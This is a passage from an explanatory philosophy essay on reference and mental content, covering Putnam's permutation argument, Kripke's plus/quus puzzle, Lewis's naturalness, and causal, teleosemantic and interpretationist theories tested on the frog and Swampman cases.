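"Nana is a cat" is true on both the ordinary and the permuted interpretation. On the permuted one, "Nana" refers to the dog, and "is a cat" is true of the dog. "Rex is a cat" remains false because "Rex" now refers to the mat, and "is a cat" is not true of the mat. "Nana is on Mat" remains true because "Mat" now refers to the cat, and "is on" now holds of the dog and the cat, in that order. "Every cat is on Mat" also remains true, because "is a cat" is now true only of the dog, and the dog bears the new "is on" relation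 to the cat.

The proof that every sentence keeps its truth value has three steps. Write I for the ordinary interpretation and J for the permuted one.

(1) Take a simple sentence that applies a predicate F to names t₁, …, tₙ. It is true on I just when F, on I, holds of the objects I(t₁), …, I(tₙ) in that order. J applies π to both these objects and the extension of F. Since π never sends two objects to the same object, the resulting objects are in the resulting extension just when the original objects were in the original extension.

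(2) The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it stays the same too.

(3) For "everything" and "something", let a variable stand for an object *x* on I and for π(*x*) on J. By the first two steps, whatever holds of *x* on I holds of π(*x*) on J. Since every object is π(*x*) for some *x*, "everything" and "something" range over the same objects on J as on I.

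Three objects have six permutations, one of which leaves everything in place, so this tiny language has five rivals to its ordinary interpretation. With ten named objects, there would be more than three and a half million rivals.

A rival interpretation can make the same sentences true as the original even if the facts are different, for example if the cat gets off the mat. Putnam states a theorem to this effect in the appendix to his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He takes an interpretation to give each predicate an intension, which determines what the predicate is true of in every possible world. If, in at least one world, some predicate is true of some things but not of everything, then there is a second interpretation that disagrees with the first but makes the same sentences true in every possible world.

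As stated, the theorem needs a small proviso. The relation "is the same thing as" holds between some pairs of objects and not others, but no permutation changes which pairs those are. If a language's only predicate expressed that relation, a permutation would therefore not change what the predicate refers to. The proviso does not affect any language with a word for cats.

Putnam's own example concerns the sentence "a cat is on a mat". He gives "cat" and "mat" new intensions and leaves "on" alone:

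- In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" is true of cherries and "mat" is true of trees.
- In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual extensions.
- In all other worlds, "cat" is true of cherries and "mat" is true of quarks.

No cherry is ever on a quark, so the reinterpreted sentence is false in the last group of worlds and true in all the others. It is therefore true in exactly the same worlds as the ordinary sentence, even though "cat" now refers to cherries in our world.

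This is a problem for the idea that use settles reference, because people accept and reject whole sentences. Someone who says "there's a cat on the mat" when she sees one, and draws the usual conclusions, would behave the same way under any of the rival interpretations. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) calls the limits that observation and theory place on an interpretation "operational and theoretical constraints". An interpretation that swaps cats and dogs meets all of them if it adjusts every other predicate to match.

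### Any structure on enough things

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if this were true, we would know almost nothing about that world.

Newman first explains what it is for two systems to have the same structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group, and a line between two dots whenever the corresponding people know each other. The people and the dots have the same structure, although knowing someone is a very different relation from being joined by a line. In general, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners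 in the other.

Suppose all I know about the unperceived world is that *some* relation gives it the structure W. Newman points out that any collection with the right number of things has a relation with structure W. To find one, I pair each thing with a dot in a diagram of W, and count two things as related if a line joins their dots. So all I know about the unperceived world is how many things it contains.

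Russell could answer that he meant real relations, and that this one is fictitious because it is only a list of pairs. Newman considers four objects named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure that requires a relation between *a* and each of the other three, but between no other pairs. "Having names from different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is not just a list. It is trivial, but to exclude it Russell would have to say that only *important* relations count. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as one of the basic, unanalysable features of the world. He concluded that Russell has to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being next to something in a causal sequence. Chalmers's structuralism makes a similar concession by not replacing the terms "cause" and "law" with variables.

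*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) argues that the objection applies only on one reading of Russell. It applies if he meant that we know only that some relations exist that make our theory true, because we would then know only how many things there are. If he meant that we know the structure of particular relations, we know a great deal, but someone who takes this reading has to explain how our thoughts came to be about those relations rather than others.

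In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) applies similar reasoning to language. He imagines an ideal theory, which is consistent, elegant and fits every observation, and asks whether it could still be false. Suppose the world contains infinitely many things, as the theory implies. By a result in mathematical logic, the theory is then true of some abstract collection with as many members as there are things in the world. Putnam pairs the members with the things and uses the pairing to assign referents to the theory's words, which makes the theory true of the world. If nothing else determines what the words refer to, an ideal theory cannot be false.

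The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating this argument. Lewis also points out that the argument applies to more than ideal theories, because any world can make any theory true unless the world has too few things or the theory contradicts itself.

This conclusion is more alarming than the one about three objects, because a permutation leaves false sentences false, so a speaker can still be wrong about the world, while Putnam's argument from the ideal theory would make most errors impossible. But his argument needs an extra premise, which Lewis calls *global descriptivism*: our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory true, or come closest to doing so. Parts of our language do work something like this. A detective can decide to use the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the words in that description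 already refer. If every word had to get its reference this way at once, the detective would have no such words to use. Lewis takes it as obvious that a consistent theory can be false, so he concludes that something besides our theories must constrain reference.

### Plus and quus

The paradox that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein does not involve rearranging anything. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57. There must be some such limit, since I have done only finitely many sums. Someone now asks me for 68 + 57, and I answer 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke introduces a sceptic who suggests that by "+" I have always meant a different function, quus:

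x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If I meant quus, I should have answered 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. All the sums I have ever done agree with both plus and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about me makes it true that I meant plus.

Giving myself a rule for adding does not settle what I meant by "add", because the words in the rule are open to the same doubt. Suppose the rule was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. I have used the word "count" only finitely many times, so perhaps I meant by it something that agrees with counting unless one of the original heaps has 57 or more things in it. A special feeling that goes with adding does not settle what I meant either, because a feeling does not determine an answer for every pair of numbers.

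A more promising suggestion is that I meant plus because I was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that I have no dispositions for some numbers, because they are too long for me to take in before I die. I am also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, but we don't conclude that I mean a function that includes those mistakes. In any case, if I mean plus, then 125 is the answer I *ought* to give, whereas a disposition determines only what I *will* say.

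According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life constitutes what she means. Kripke then describes a "sceptical solution", which gives up the search for such a fact and instead describes when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, roughly when her answers agree with theirs often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke endorses neither the sceptical argument nor this solution. He presents them as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him.

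This doubt differs from the one about permutations. A permuted interpretation never changes the truth value of a sentence, but "68 + 57 = 125" is true if "+" means plus and false if it means quus. So if I had a complete and error-free list of the answers I would give, it would rule out quus but not any permutation. On the other hand, my causal contact with Nana might show that her name refers to her rather than to the dog, but I have no causal contact with plus or quus.

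### Does a cause have to be described?

Putnam considered and rejected a causal answer to the permutation argument in 1977 and 1980. On this answer, which relies on the causal constraint, "cat" refers to cats and not to dogs because cats have caused people to use the word as they do. Putnam argued that saying reference depends on causes is "just adding more theory", since it adds a sentence in which "causes" needs a referent as much as "cat" does.

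We can illustrate his point by adding people to the three-object example, along with the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'". A permuted interpretation assigns a new relation to "cause" as well as reinterpreting the other words, so the sentence remains true even if "cat" refers to dogs. Adding the sentence to our theory therefore rules out none of the rival interpretations.

Lewis replies that this argument rests on a mistake about what a constraint is. The causal theorist requires that a word actually stand in the causal relation to what an interpretation assigns to it, not that the interpretation make the *sentences* of the causal theory true. Whether cats cause people to say "cat" does not depend on what anyone means by "cause". If the relation has to hold, an interpretation that assigns dogs to "cat" is wrong, whatever it assigns to "cause".

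Lewis thinks Putnam's retort is tempting partly because of how debates work. A challenger asks how words can refer determinately, and someone answers by describing a causal relation. The challenger then demands proof that the words of the answer refer determinately, and can repeat this demand forever. The person answering cannot win the debate, but the answer may still be correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the very relation it describes. Lewis credits this diagnosis to the philosopher Michael Devitt.

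Lewis also finds a deeper reason for the retort in Putnam's claim that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If words refer as they do only because we decide they should, then any constraint on reference is something we say or think, and so really is more theory. Lewis concludes that reference is not entirely up to us. Kripke's example of a man who misremembers where he got the name "Cicero" also suggests this, since the name refers to the orator whatever the man believes about its history.

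Lewis's rejoinder succeeds, and Putnam's own position gives two further reasons to accept it. First, Putnam exempts philosophers who say the mind grasps its objects by some non-natural power, and objects only that science gives us no reason to believe in such a power. Lewis asks why Putnam's retort should work against "causes" but not "grasps". Second, Putnam relies on a causal constraint himself when he argues that a brain in a vat cannot refer to vats. A defender could say that Putnam accepts causal claims about reference as part of our overall theory, and objects only to using them to attach the whole theory to the world from outside. That would fit Ebbs's reading of the vat argument, on which we start from what we already believe.

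But defenders of the causal answer have to accept that a speaker may be unable to discover what determines the reference of her own words. They also have to say *which* causal relation matters, since light and eyes help cause people to say "rabbit" too. And in Quine's original example, causal contact alone does not favour rabbits over rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts, because all three are involved whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai".

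### Natural properties

Lewis looks for a constraint in the things that words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, on his view, every set of objects has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set. This is why Newman and Putnam can easily find relations and extensions to suit their purposes. But Lewis thinks that only a few of these properties reflect real similarities among things. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of negative charge, which Lewis would count as far more natural than the property of either having negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

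Lewis adapts G. H. Merrill's proposal that words can refer only to natural things and classes. For Lewis, things are more or less eligible to be referred to, depending on how natural they are. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. A definition of "cat" in the language of physics would be very long, but a definition of a random collection of cats, cherries and puddles would be far longer.

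The correct interpretation is then the one that best balances making our theories mostly true against assigning eligible referents. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes this as adding a constraint to "fit", the requirement that an interpretation match each sentence with the right content. The best balance can still give a word an unnatural referent. Philosophers use "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. The word refers to those things because nothing more natural comes close to fitting the way philosophers use it.

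This constraint can rule out an interpretation that exchanges cats and dogs, even though dogs are about as natural a kind as cats, because the exchange requires adjustments elsewhere. "Weighs four kilograms" would have to be true of a dog whenever the cat it replaces weighs four kilograms. "Is on" would have to hold between a dog and a mat when some particular cat is on the mat. These are very unnatural properties and relations, so the interpretation as a whole fits the constraint badly.

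Eligibility leaves reference unsettled only where the world is symmetrical. Suppose the universe had two perfectly matching halves. Swapping each thing with its counterpart would preserve every natural property and relation, so eligibility could not determine whether "Nana" refers to my cat or to her counterpart. My causal contact with one of them could determine this, so the constraints work better together than separately.

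Naturalness also provides an answer to Kripke's sceptic. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that someone who adds carries on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas someone who follows the rule for quus has to do something different. I had no intention of doing something different at 57, so I meant plus. Most people want to give this answer at first, and it is a good one if there is an objective difference between carrying on in the same way and doing something different.

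Many philosophers doubt that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the view that talk of naturalness mistakenly projects human interests onto the world. Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answers that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts such differences. This answer is more convincing for a physical property like charge than for a mathematical function like plus. Newman had considered counting some relations as more important than others, and had found it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. Lewis in effect accepts that it is one, because he thinks the alternative is worse.

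He also has to accept that a word's reference can follow a natural boundary the speaker knows nothing about, even where her usage departs from it. Putnam wanted to show this for "water" with the Twin Earth argument. It is less plausible for a word like "weed", which people apply to plants they don't want. If some botanical kind happened to include nearly all weeds, it would be odd to conclude that gardeners had always been referring to that kind and were wrong about the exceptions.

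### Accepting indeterminacy

Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy remains. In a footnote he grants that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He also borrows Hartry Field's example of the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. The word might have referred to either of two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes. Each fits part of what those physicists said, and neither is clearly the better candidate. Lewis thinks the word referred equally to both. He regards this sort of indeterminacy as harmless because the rival interpretations have so much in common.

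Quine went further and held that it makes sense to say what a speaker's words refer to only relative to a way of translating them into another language, a view he called *ontological relativity*. The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed that nothing settles what words refer to. But according to *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo* (González Hernández, 2024), he denied that this supports ontological relativity. The difficulty with ontological relativity is that if the words of every language have many interpretations, translating a speaker's words into another language will not settle what they refer to.

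Someone who accepts the permutation argument can still hold that sentences have definite truth conditions. All the permuted interpretations make the same sentences true and preserve what follows from what. They also make "my word 'cat' refers to cats" true, because they reassign "refers" as well. By Putnam's theorem, they make the same sentences true in every possible world, so each sentence keeps its truth condition. Part of the lesson of Twin Earth also survives. Oscar's thought that there is water in the glass is true if the glass contains H2O, and his twin's is true if it contains XYZ. A permutation may change what "water" refers to in each thought, but it doesn't change this difference in their truth conditions.

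Such a person gives up the claim that one part of her thought is about one thing rather than another. That claim is hard to give up when I look at Nana and think that she is asleep. I seem to be thinking about her, not about a dog or the rest of the universe. It would be strange to say that this is correct only on one of many equally good interpretations of me.

Accepting the paradox about plus and quus is worse, because the rival interpretations disagree about which sentences are true. There would then be no fact about the content of a whole thought. A sceptic who says that no sentence has a determinate meaning must apply this to that claim itself. Perhaps she can still use her argument against people who believe in facts about meaning, but it is hard to see how she could offer its conclusion as the truth.

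Putnam did not accept that reference is radically indeterminate. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains that he took the threat of indeterminacy to show that metaphysical realism must be false. He proposed to explain understanding by how people verify sentences, rather than by a relation between words and a world that exists independently of any description. On this view, nobody has to choose among interpretations from outside the language, and "'cat' refers to cats" is trivially true. But then truth cannot differ from what ideal investigators would accept. Most people think that some event in the distant past might have left no trace, so even an ideal theory could be wrong about it.

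Rejecting the extra premise that Putnam needs, and letting causes and natural similarities help determine what words refer to, has fewer drawbacks than accepting the premise. This doesn't fully answer the linguist's question about "gavagai". But a rabbit, its parts and its present stage are all in the same patch of grass, so the difficulty of choosing among them gives no one a reason to worry that her thoughts are about something far away from what she sees.

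## What could give an internal state one content and not another?

If causes help determine what a word or thought refers to, we need to know which causes count. A *theory of content* explains which facts give a state the content it has. Most of these theories try to describe those facts without words like "means" or "is about", because using them would assume what the theory is supposed to explain. Philosophers often compare the theories by asking what each implies about the content of a frog's internal states.

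A frog surrounded by motionless insects will starve, but it will leap at almost anything small that moves. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects around a metal hemisphere in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded when a small dark object moved into view, but not to a change in the lighting or to the straight edge of a large object. These fibres did not respond when the researchers moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, or when they fixed a fly-sized object to the photograph and moved both together. They responded strongly when the object moved across the photograph. The researchers were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

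The frog discussed in the philosophical literature is a simpler case. It has an internal state, R, which occurs when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. R makes the frog dart out its tongue. Suppose someone pulls a pellet past the frog on a thread, and the frog snaps at it. If R has the content *there is a fly* or *there is food*, the frog is mistaken. If R has the content *there is something small, dark and moving*, the frog is right, even though the pellet is inedible.

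In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sorts theories of content by whether they appeal to *information* or *use*. On an information principle, what a state represents depends on what causes it, or at least on what it correlates with, while on a use principle it depends on what the state causes in further processing and behaviour. Small dark moving things cause R, and R causes snapping, which usually gets the frog some food. Much of the disagreement about the frog comes from weighing these two facts differently.

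### Causes and mistakes

The simplest information theory is that R represents whatever causes R. But pellets sometimes cause R, so on this theory R represents pellets as well as flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Anything that fools the frog becomes part of what R represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory gives R the disjunctive content *fly or pellet* when its content should be just *fly*.

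The problem also arises without mistakes. If a friend's story about her childhood dog reminds me of my cat, her story causes my thought, but the thought is about my cat. The related *distality problem* arises because there are many steps between a fly and R. Light reflects off the fly and forms an image on the frog's retina, and both the light and the image cause R as much as the fly does.

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, started from a stricter relation than causation, which he called indication. Given suitable background conditions,

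R indicates C if and only if P(C | R) = 1.

In other words, C is certain to be present whenever R occurs. Dretske's example is a ringing doorbell, which indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels started ringing them too, it would no longer indicate this.

A state can represent something that isn't there, so representation requires more than indication. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left, so it can be wrong.

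This makes room for error but does not give R the content *fly*. Suppose flies cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of R, and drifting seeds cause the other five. Then P(fly | R) = 0.95, so R does not indicate flies, but it does indicate small dark moving things, because P(small dark moving thing | R) = 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, natural selection cannot favour a state for doing something that no state of its kind has ever done. If seeds sometimes fooled the frog's ancestors, R never indicated flies and so could not have acquired the function of indicating them. Relaxing the requirement of certainty wouldn't help much. Every fly that triggers R is small, dark and moving, so R is always at least as good a sign of small dark moving things as it is of flies.

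The distality problem also remains. Dretske illustrated it with ocean bacteria that thrive where there is little oxygen. Their internal magnets point them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into oxygen-poor mud, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. In that case the magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

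Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature can misrepresent something only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, and then by other signs, there would be no fixed list of nearer causes that R had the function of indicating. Barry Loewer replied that the learning ends when the animal dies, and the list is then complete. The requirement would also prevent innate perceptual states from ever being wrong. Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content at all. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving the disjunction and distality problems together "the hard problem" for theories that appeal only to causes and probabilities.

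### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to distinguish the right causes from the wrong ones without appealing to functions. When a fox in poor light makes me think of a dog, it does so only because dogs make me think of dogs. If dogs did not have this effect on me, a fox that I mistook for a dog wouldn't have it either. But dogs would still make me think of dogs even if foxes never fooled me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* states the theory as three conditions. R means X if:

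(1) It is a law that Xs cause R.

(2) If anything else, Y, also causes R, its doing so depends on Xs causing R, but not vice versa.

(3) This dependence holds at a single time. If the connection between Xs and R broke, the connection between Ys and R would break at once.

The third condition rules out merely historical dependence. A dog learns to salivate at a bell only because food already made it salivate, but its salivation does not mean food.

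These conditions favour small dark moving things as the content of the frog's state. If the frog stopped responding to those, it would stop responding to flies. But if flies turned pale and no longer set it off, it would still snap at other dark specks. On this theory, the frog that snaps at the pellet has made no mistake.

However, the same reasoning seems to imply that R is about a pattern on the frog's own retina. If small dark things began to look different, they would no longer cause R, but the old retinal pattern still would. The connection between small dark things and R therefore depends on the connection between the retinal pattern and R, and not the other way round. This argument assumes that only one pattern causes R. A person can recognise a dog by many different sights and sounds, and could still do so after losing any one of them, so there may be no single connection on which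 all the others depend.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that an electrode in the right place could produce almost any brain state. Its effect would not depend on dogs or flies, so condition (2) fails for nearly every state we have. They also point out that when nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite, a person who stopped responding to one would have stopped responding to the other. Each response depended on the other, so her thought could not be about either one alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it could not be about jade in general either. The same would be true of Oscar's thoughts about water if he lived where he could encounter both H2O and XYZ.

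It is also hard to see why such dependences would exist. The natural explanation is that foxes cause my thoughts of dogs because I take them for dogs, but this assumes the content of my thought, which the theory was supposed to explain.

### What selection favoured

Teleosemantic theories explain content by biological function, and most of them explain function by natural selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. We have hearts because pumping helped our ancestors survive, and the thumping was a side effect. The function of the heart is therefore to pump, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Likewise, an internal state can fail to do what it is for, which is how these theories explain error.

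Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish snapping at flies from snapping at specks, because if all the specks in a frog's pond were flies, both would have been equally good for its ancestors. Defenders reply that traits spread because of what made them useful, not because of everything that accompanied it, as the heart shows. This answers Fodor's objection well, but it leaves a problem that Karen Neander raised. R helped ancestral frogs by responding to small dark moving things, and responding to them helped because it got the frogs food. Both are steps in the same causal process and neither is a side effect, so a teleosemantic theory has to say which step fixes the content.

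Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses R, which she calls R's *consumer*. Here it is the system that controls how the frog catches prey. She asks what had to be true on the occasions when acting on R helped such systems survive in frogs. Ancestral frogs benefited only when there was food where they snapped, so R has the content *there is frog food there*, and the frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. R can have this content even if there was often no food, as long as there was food often enough to make snapping worthwhile. In this respect Millikan's rule is more realistic than Dretske's, which requires certainty.

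Millikan's rule may make contents too specific. A diseased fly or a nearby crow could have killed the frog, so the frog arguably benefited only when the food was uninfected and no crow was near. It is implausible that R represents all of that. Millikan can set aside conditions that never vary, such as gravity and oxygen, because she requires that the represented condition normally vary with the state, but this requirement may not exclude infections and crows.

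Paul Pietroski raises a different worry with imaginary animals called kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state, B, that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, B therefore represents places free of snorf and no kimu represents red, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this and argues that what a state represents need not be the property that triggers it. Her reply is somewhat convincing for concepts like *water*, which refers to a substance whose chemical nature does not affect our senses. It is less convincing for the kimu, because nothing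 they do seems to require thinking about snorf.

Neander's own theory avoids this result by looking at how the system *produces* R. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It cannot respond to how nutritious a thing is, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. R therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and B represents red. The frog is not wrong about the pellet, but a frog with a damaged thalamus is wrong when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are not small, dark specks. Neander also thinks these contents suit the science of vision, in which a visual system represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents anything hidden.

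She adds a rule for the distality problem. A visual system that responds to flies or specks must also respond to the light they reflect, but it responds to the light as a means of responding to the specks, not the other way round. When selection favoured both responses because one was a means to the other, the content is the more distant cause, in this case the specks. This improves on Dretske's appeal to learning because it also covers states that an animal is born with.

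But what the frog needs seems to matter as well as what its eyes detect. *Darwin and Disjunction* defends the appeal to natural selection against Fodor by pointing to foraging theory, which studies how animals search for food. According to the paper, a representation counts as a solution to an evolutionary problem only under certain descriptions, and the generalisations of foraging theory depend on using the right ones. A biologist would mention food to explain why frogs snap at all, and size and movement to explain how they find their targets. Nicholas Agar combines the two by proposing that R represents small, dark, moving food. David Papineau thinks there is no determinate answer to what R represents in a creature without separate beliefs and desires.

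Neander's theory covers only perceptual states, and it is not obvious how to extend it to thoughts about democracy or tomorrow. Tomorrow does not cause our thoughts about it. Unicorns do not exist, so they have never helped anyone survive, and quarks are everywhere, so natural selection could not have favoured an ability to respond to their presence. Some teleosemanticists hope to build such concepts out of simpler ones. Millikan instead argues that new states get their functions from the mechanisms that produce them. Natural selection gave octopuses a mechanism for producing camouflage, so a pattern on an octopus's skin has the function of matching the rocks behind it, even if no octopus has produced that pattern before. A mechanism for learning to recognise faces could similarly give someone a state with the function of recognising one new person.

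### Learning and exploited correspondences

Nicholas Shea relies less on evolution. He holds that functions can also come from learning and design, provided that a system's internal states reliably guide it to success (Landau and Keren 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). If a wasp stings a frog and the frog learns to leave wasps alone, the feedback gives a new function to the state that now controls the frog's snapping, without further generations of selection.

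Shea also requires that the system exploit some relation between its states and the world. The relation could be a correlation, like the one between R and flies, or a correspondence between two structures, like the one between distances on a map and distances on the ground. Requiring that the system use the correspondence partly answers Newman's objection that matching structures are too easy to find, because most such matches explain nothing about why an animal finds its way home.

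The requirement that the relation help to explain success seems to favour food as the content of R, because R's correlation with food explains why snapping keeps the frog alive. But R's correlation with small dark moving things also helps explain how the frog catches its food. Allowing learning as well as evolution to give states content lets more states have it, but doesn't make the choice between food and small dark moving things much easier.

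### Links with other states

According to theories of *inferential role*, a state's content depends on its links with other states rather than on evolutionary history. The inferences a thinker makes to and from the state are especially important. This works well for logical words. Someone who infers "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and infers each of them from "A and B", means *and* by "and", even though no object called "and" has ever caused her to use the word.

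The theory gives no clear answer about the frog, because R has so few links. R leads to turning and snapping, and perhaps has less effect when the frog is full. As far as we know, the frog doesn't infer that the thing has wings or that it will be nourishing. Either inference would help to show that R is about flies or food rather than specks. One could conclude that R has no content or that its content is very indeterminate.

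People have many more links between their states, but these still seem insufficient for reference. Oscar and his twin make the same inferences with the word "water" but refer to different liquids, and a permutation preserves every inference while changing what all the words refer to. It is also unclear which links matter. If all of them do, two people who disagree about anything to do with flies have different concepts of a fly. If only some do, the theory needs a principled way to separate the inferences that make up the concept from ordinary beliefs about flies, and many philosophers follow Quine in doubting that there is one.

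### Solving for Karl

In 1974, Lewis asked readers to imagine a man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind or language. The problem is to work out from the physical facts what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis was replying to Davidson, who had called this task *radical interpretation* in 1973.

Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, states directed at something that can be true or false, like the claim that there is beer in the fridge. *Interpretationism* is the view that a subject has whatever attitudes the best interpretation assigns to it, and that the best interpretation is roughly the one that makes the subject most rational. If Karl walks to the fridge, we can explain this by supposing that he wants a beer and believes there is one inside. His walk would make no sense if he wanted a beer but believed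 the fridge was empty. We could make sense of it by adding more attitudes, such as a wish to practise walking, but they would have to fit everything else he does.

Interpretationists differ about what evidence determines the interpretation. Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter may use only Karl's behaviour. He places Davidson in a broadly behaviourist tradition with Quine and with Daniel Dennett, who describes the interpreter as taking the "intentional stance". Lewis also allows facts about what happens inside Karl's head. Two systems could behave the same way for very different internal reasons, and an interpreter limited to behaviour would have to treat them alike.

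Interpretationism doesn't easily settle whether a frog's thoughts are about specks or food. If we say that the frog wants food and believes there is food in front of it, its snapping is sensible, but it is often wrong. If we say that it wants to swallow small dark moving things, it is almost never wrong, but its desire seems pointless. The kimu raise the same question. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's verdict on them by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sunrise. But wanting to watch the sunrise is a good reason too, and it also explains why a kimu would approach a red flag among snorf.

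Dennett is content to leave such cases unsettled. Lewis adds his naturalness constraint for people, because without it too many interpretations would make Karl rational.

### Combining information and use

Chalmers reports that many believe neither information nor use can provide a complete theory by itself. Information explains content well in perception, where states respond to things in front of the thinker, but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations equally good. Theories increasingly appeal to both. Chalmers has defended the view that something like information mostly determines content in perception, while inferential role mostly determines it in thought. Robert Williams similarly combines teleosemantics for perception with interpretationism for thought.

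Such combinations are attractive because each part supplies something the other lacks. If perception already connects some of Karl's states to cats and mats, the links among his other states no longer have to determine the contents of all his states at once, and an interpretation that permutes all the objects in the world no longer fits. How he uses his perceptual states in planning and reasoning can in turn help determine what his more abstract thoughts are about.

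A theory that combines information and use still needs a rule for cases where the two disagree, as they do in the frog, where R's causes favour specks as its content and its effects favour food. Papineau's view that nothing settles the matter may be enough for the frog. This is harder to say about people, who can think *that's only a dark speck, not a fly* and mean something definite by it. Frances Egan commented on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no existing informational or teleological theory gives mental states the fine-grained, determinate contents we assume they have. The post, which is framed as a response to sceptical colleagues at Rutgers, maintains that the theories have made important progress. Both can be right, since the theories explain how a state could be mistaken about something but don't show how a thought could be about flies specifically.

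### Swampman

Theories that explain content by history must also account for minds that have no history. Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the particles there form an exact physical copy of him. This *Swampman* walks to Davidson's house and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, his brain states therefore have no functions and no contents, so he has no beliefs about philosophy or anything else.

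Many people find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want to explain the mind in terms that fit natural science. Swampman was their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

On almost any view, Swampman cannot have certain thoughts. He cannot remember Davidson's childhood, and he is wrong if he thinks that the house is his. No chain of speakers connects his word "Cicero" to the Roman orator, so on Kripke's account the word does not refer to the orator. Under Putnam's causal constraint, he cannot at first think about trees either, although that could change soon after he opens his eyes. Davidson offered the example as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which also appealed to a thinker's history but was not teleological. The intuition that counts specifically against teleosemantics is that at least *some* of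 Swampman's states are true or false from the start.

Defenders make several replies:

- Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact copy of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move. We might say that the gauge is broken, but nobody designed it to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do. Perhaps we are making the same mistake when we say that Swampman has beliefs.
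- Millikan and Neander compare content to water. If the underlying nature of content turns out to be historical, then Swampman's states only seem to have content, just as XYZ only seems to be water.
- Others accept that Swampman shares Davidson's narrow content, but this alone does not make a belief true or false.

The comparison with water is the strongest of these replies because it explains why our intuitions about Swampman might be wrong. But it makes the case against his thoughts having content only as strong as the case for historical theories in general, and teleosemanticists disagree even about the frog. The reply is also harder to accept if conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body. Swampman would then experience red when he looked at a tomato. It would presumably seem to him that something was red, and this already looks like a state with content. Dretske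 answers that experience depends on history too, so Swampman is not conscious of anything. That is consistent, but it means giving up a second strong intuition to explain away the first.

Shea's position requires less. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, so his first sentence means nothing. But on this view, once Swampman starts to learn from what works and what doesn't, his states can acquire contents in the ordinary way, and he might be thinking about trees within a week.

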